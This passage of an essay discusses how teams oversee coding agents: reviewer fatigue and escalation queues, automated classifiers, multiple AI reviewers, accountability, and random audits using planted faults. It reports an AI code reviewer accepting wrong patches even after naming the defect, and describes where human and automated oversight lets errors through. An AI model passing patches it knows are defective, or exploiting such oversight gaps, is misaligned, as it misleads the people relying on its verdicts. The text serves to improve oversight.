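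Reviewing more changes can also cost more than it saves. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 daily changes are wrong. The riskiest 5 percent of changes contain 20 of the errors, and the next 15 percent contain another 15. A reviewer who catches 40 percent of errors would stop eight by reading the riskiest 5 percent, which costs $1,000 and prevents $3,200 of damage. Reading the next 15 percent would cost another $3,000 but stop only six more errors, preventing $2,400 of damage. A perfect reviewer would prevent $6,000 of damage with those extra reviews, which would make them worth the cost.

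This assumes that people review the 200th change as carefully as the 50th. If the longer queue reduced the catch rate to 20 percent, reviewers would stop seven errors in 33 hours, compared with eight errors in eight hours with the shorter queue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates the same effect for agents' actions. It assumes a reviewer who is reliable for the first 25 requests and then gets worse. Escalating 64 percent of actions let through 42 percent of the dangerous ones, while escalating every action let through 57 percent. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, although the drop from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's study makes that assumption more plausible.

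### Fewer escalations or more automated checks

Teams can respond to weak review by escalating less often and asking better questions. Developers seem to want this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent wanted an agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to pause when its instructions were ambiguous. A shorter queue also gives reviewers more time for each case. If the team in the example spent its 33 hours on the riskiest 50 changes, each could get 40 minutes instead of ten.

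Reviewers can't catch errors in patches that the gate never sends them. If the agent makes the same mistake on every attempt and the tests miss it, the patch will look safe and skip review. Fewer escalations can also leave reviewers out of practice. Jarmak applies Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial control rooms, which is that when automation takes over the routine work, people lose the familiarity with normal operation that they need in an emergency. Nobody has yet measured how strongly this applies to people who oversee coding agents.

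The alternative is to automate more of the checking. Anthropic's classifier was far better than people at spotting dangerous commands, and it was not affected by fatigue. AI reviewers can also complement one another. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes an engineer who ran four review tools on 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 places in the code, of which 93.4 percent were flagged by only one of the four. Some of those warnings may have been false alarms, so the figure may overstate how many additional faults each tool found.

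AI reviewers also sometimes accept a patch after identifying a defect in it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one of the models, Claude Haiku, accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have decided that the task did not require the affected behavior. A harness could escalate whenever the reviewer describes a specific defect, even if the verdict is "accept". This would catch some of these patches but also cause more false alarms.

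Giving human reviewers an AI-written review may not help them much. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and did not save time. The AI reviews also changed which parts of the code the developers focused on.

Heavy automation could also weaken reviewers' skills. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of what practitioners write about review, describes a feedback loop in which people who review superficially learn less about the code and so become worse at reviewing it later. This theory is based on opinions, but it is plausible because reading other people's changes is one way developers learn how a system works.

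Accountability also becomes unclear. LeadDev asked its survey respondents who is responsible when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. The person who requested the change was chosen by 48 percent, and the person who approved it by 14 percent. The requester may never have seen the code. Jarmak argues that someone who is named as accountable but can't reject the work, ask for more evidence or narrow its scope has no control over it. A team that merges patches without human review could instead hold the owner of the gate responsible, as long as they can tighten its rules or switch it off.

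A team can use automated checks to stop obviously dangerous commands, since people approve most of them, and leave people to decide what the software should do, such as whether the graph database should return the old sum or raise the new error. Neither approach reliably catches a wrong patch that looks correct to the tests, the AI reviewer and the person, so the team needs to find out how often that happens.

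### Random audits of work that passed

A gate's records show how many of the patches it stopped were wrong, but not how many wrong patches it accepted. Reverts and incidents reveal only some of these. To estimate the rest, the team has to closely examine a random sample of accepted patches. Few teams seem able to make this estimate now, since only 22 percent of respondents in the LeadDev survey said their organizations track defects that reach production.

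Every patch in the sample has already passed the gate's tests, so the auditor should work out the expected results from the original request, try inputs that the tests leave out and write new tests, all before reading the agent's explanation.

Suppose a team audits ten accepted patches a day for half an hour each. This takes five hours a day and covers 200 patches in 20 working days. If six of the 200 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 3 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 6 percent. If none are wrong, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent.

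These figures hold only if the auditor catches every error. If the auditor catches only half, finding six errors in 200 patches implies an error rate of about 6 percent. At the 13.6 percent catch rate from Anthropic's study, finding no errors in 200 patches would still be consistent with an error rate of about 11 percent.

The team can estimate the auditor's catch rate by adding patches with known faults to the sample, much as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. The auditor should not know which patches these are, and the harness must prevent them from merging. The planted faults should resemble the agent's real mistakes, since obvious ones would make the estimated catch rate too high.

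Planting known faults is a better way to measure reviewers' attention than to improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that readers did not detect more cancers when known cases were inserted than when two people read each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was adding short periods with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms.

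A team that audits risky patches more often than routine ones, as Anthropic does, has to weight the results by how common each kind is. Suppose the gate accepts 700 routine patches and 100 risky ones, and the team audits 50 of each. It finds one error among the routine patches (2 percent) and five among the risky ones (10 percent). Six errors in 100 audits might suggest a rate of 6 percent, but the estimate for all accepted patches is

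(700 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.10) / 800 = 0.03

or 3 percent. The risky group needs its own limit as well, because its 10 percent error rate disappears in the average.

The same method can measure how well human reviewers catch errors. A second person can audit a random sample of approved patches without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. Yu and colleagues also suggest a second look whenever one reviewer has approved many agent patches in a row. The patches may simply have been good, so the team should compare the error rate in those streaks of approvals with the rate in the random sample before concluding that the reviewer has stopped reading.
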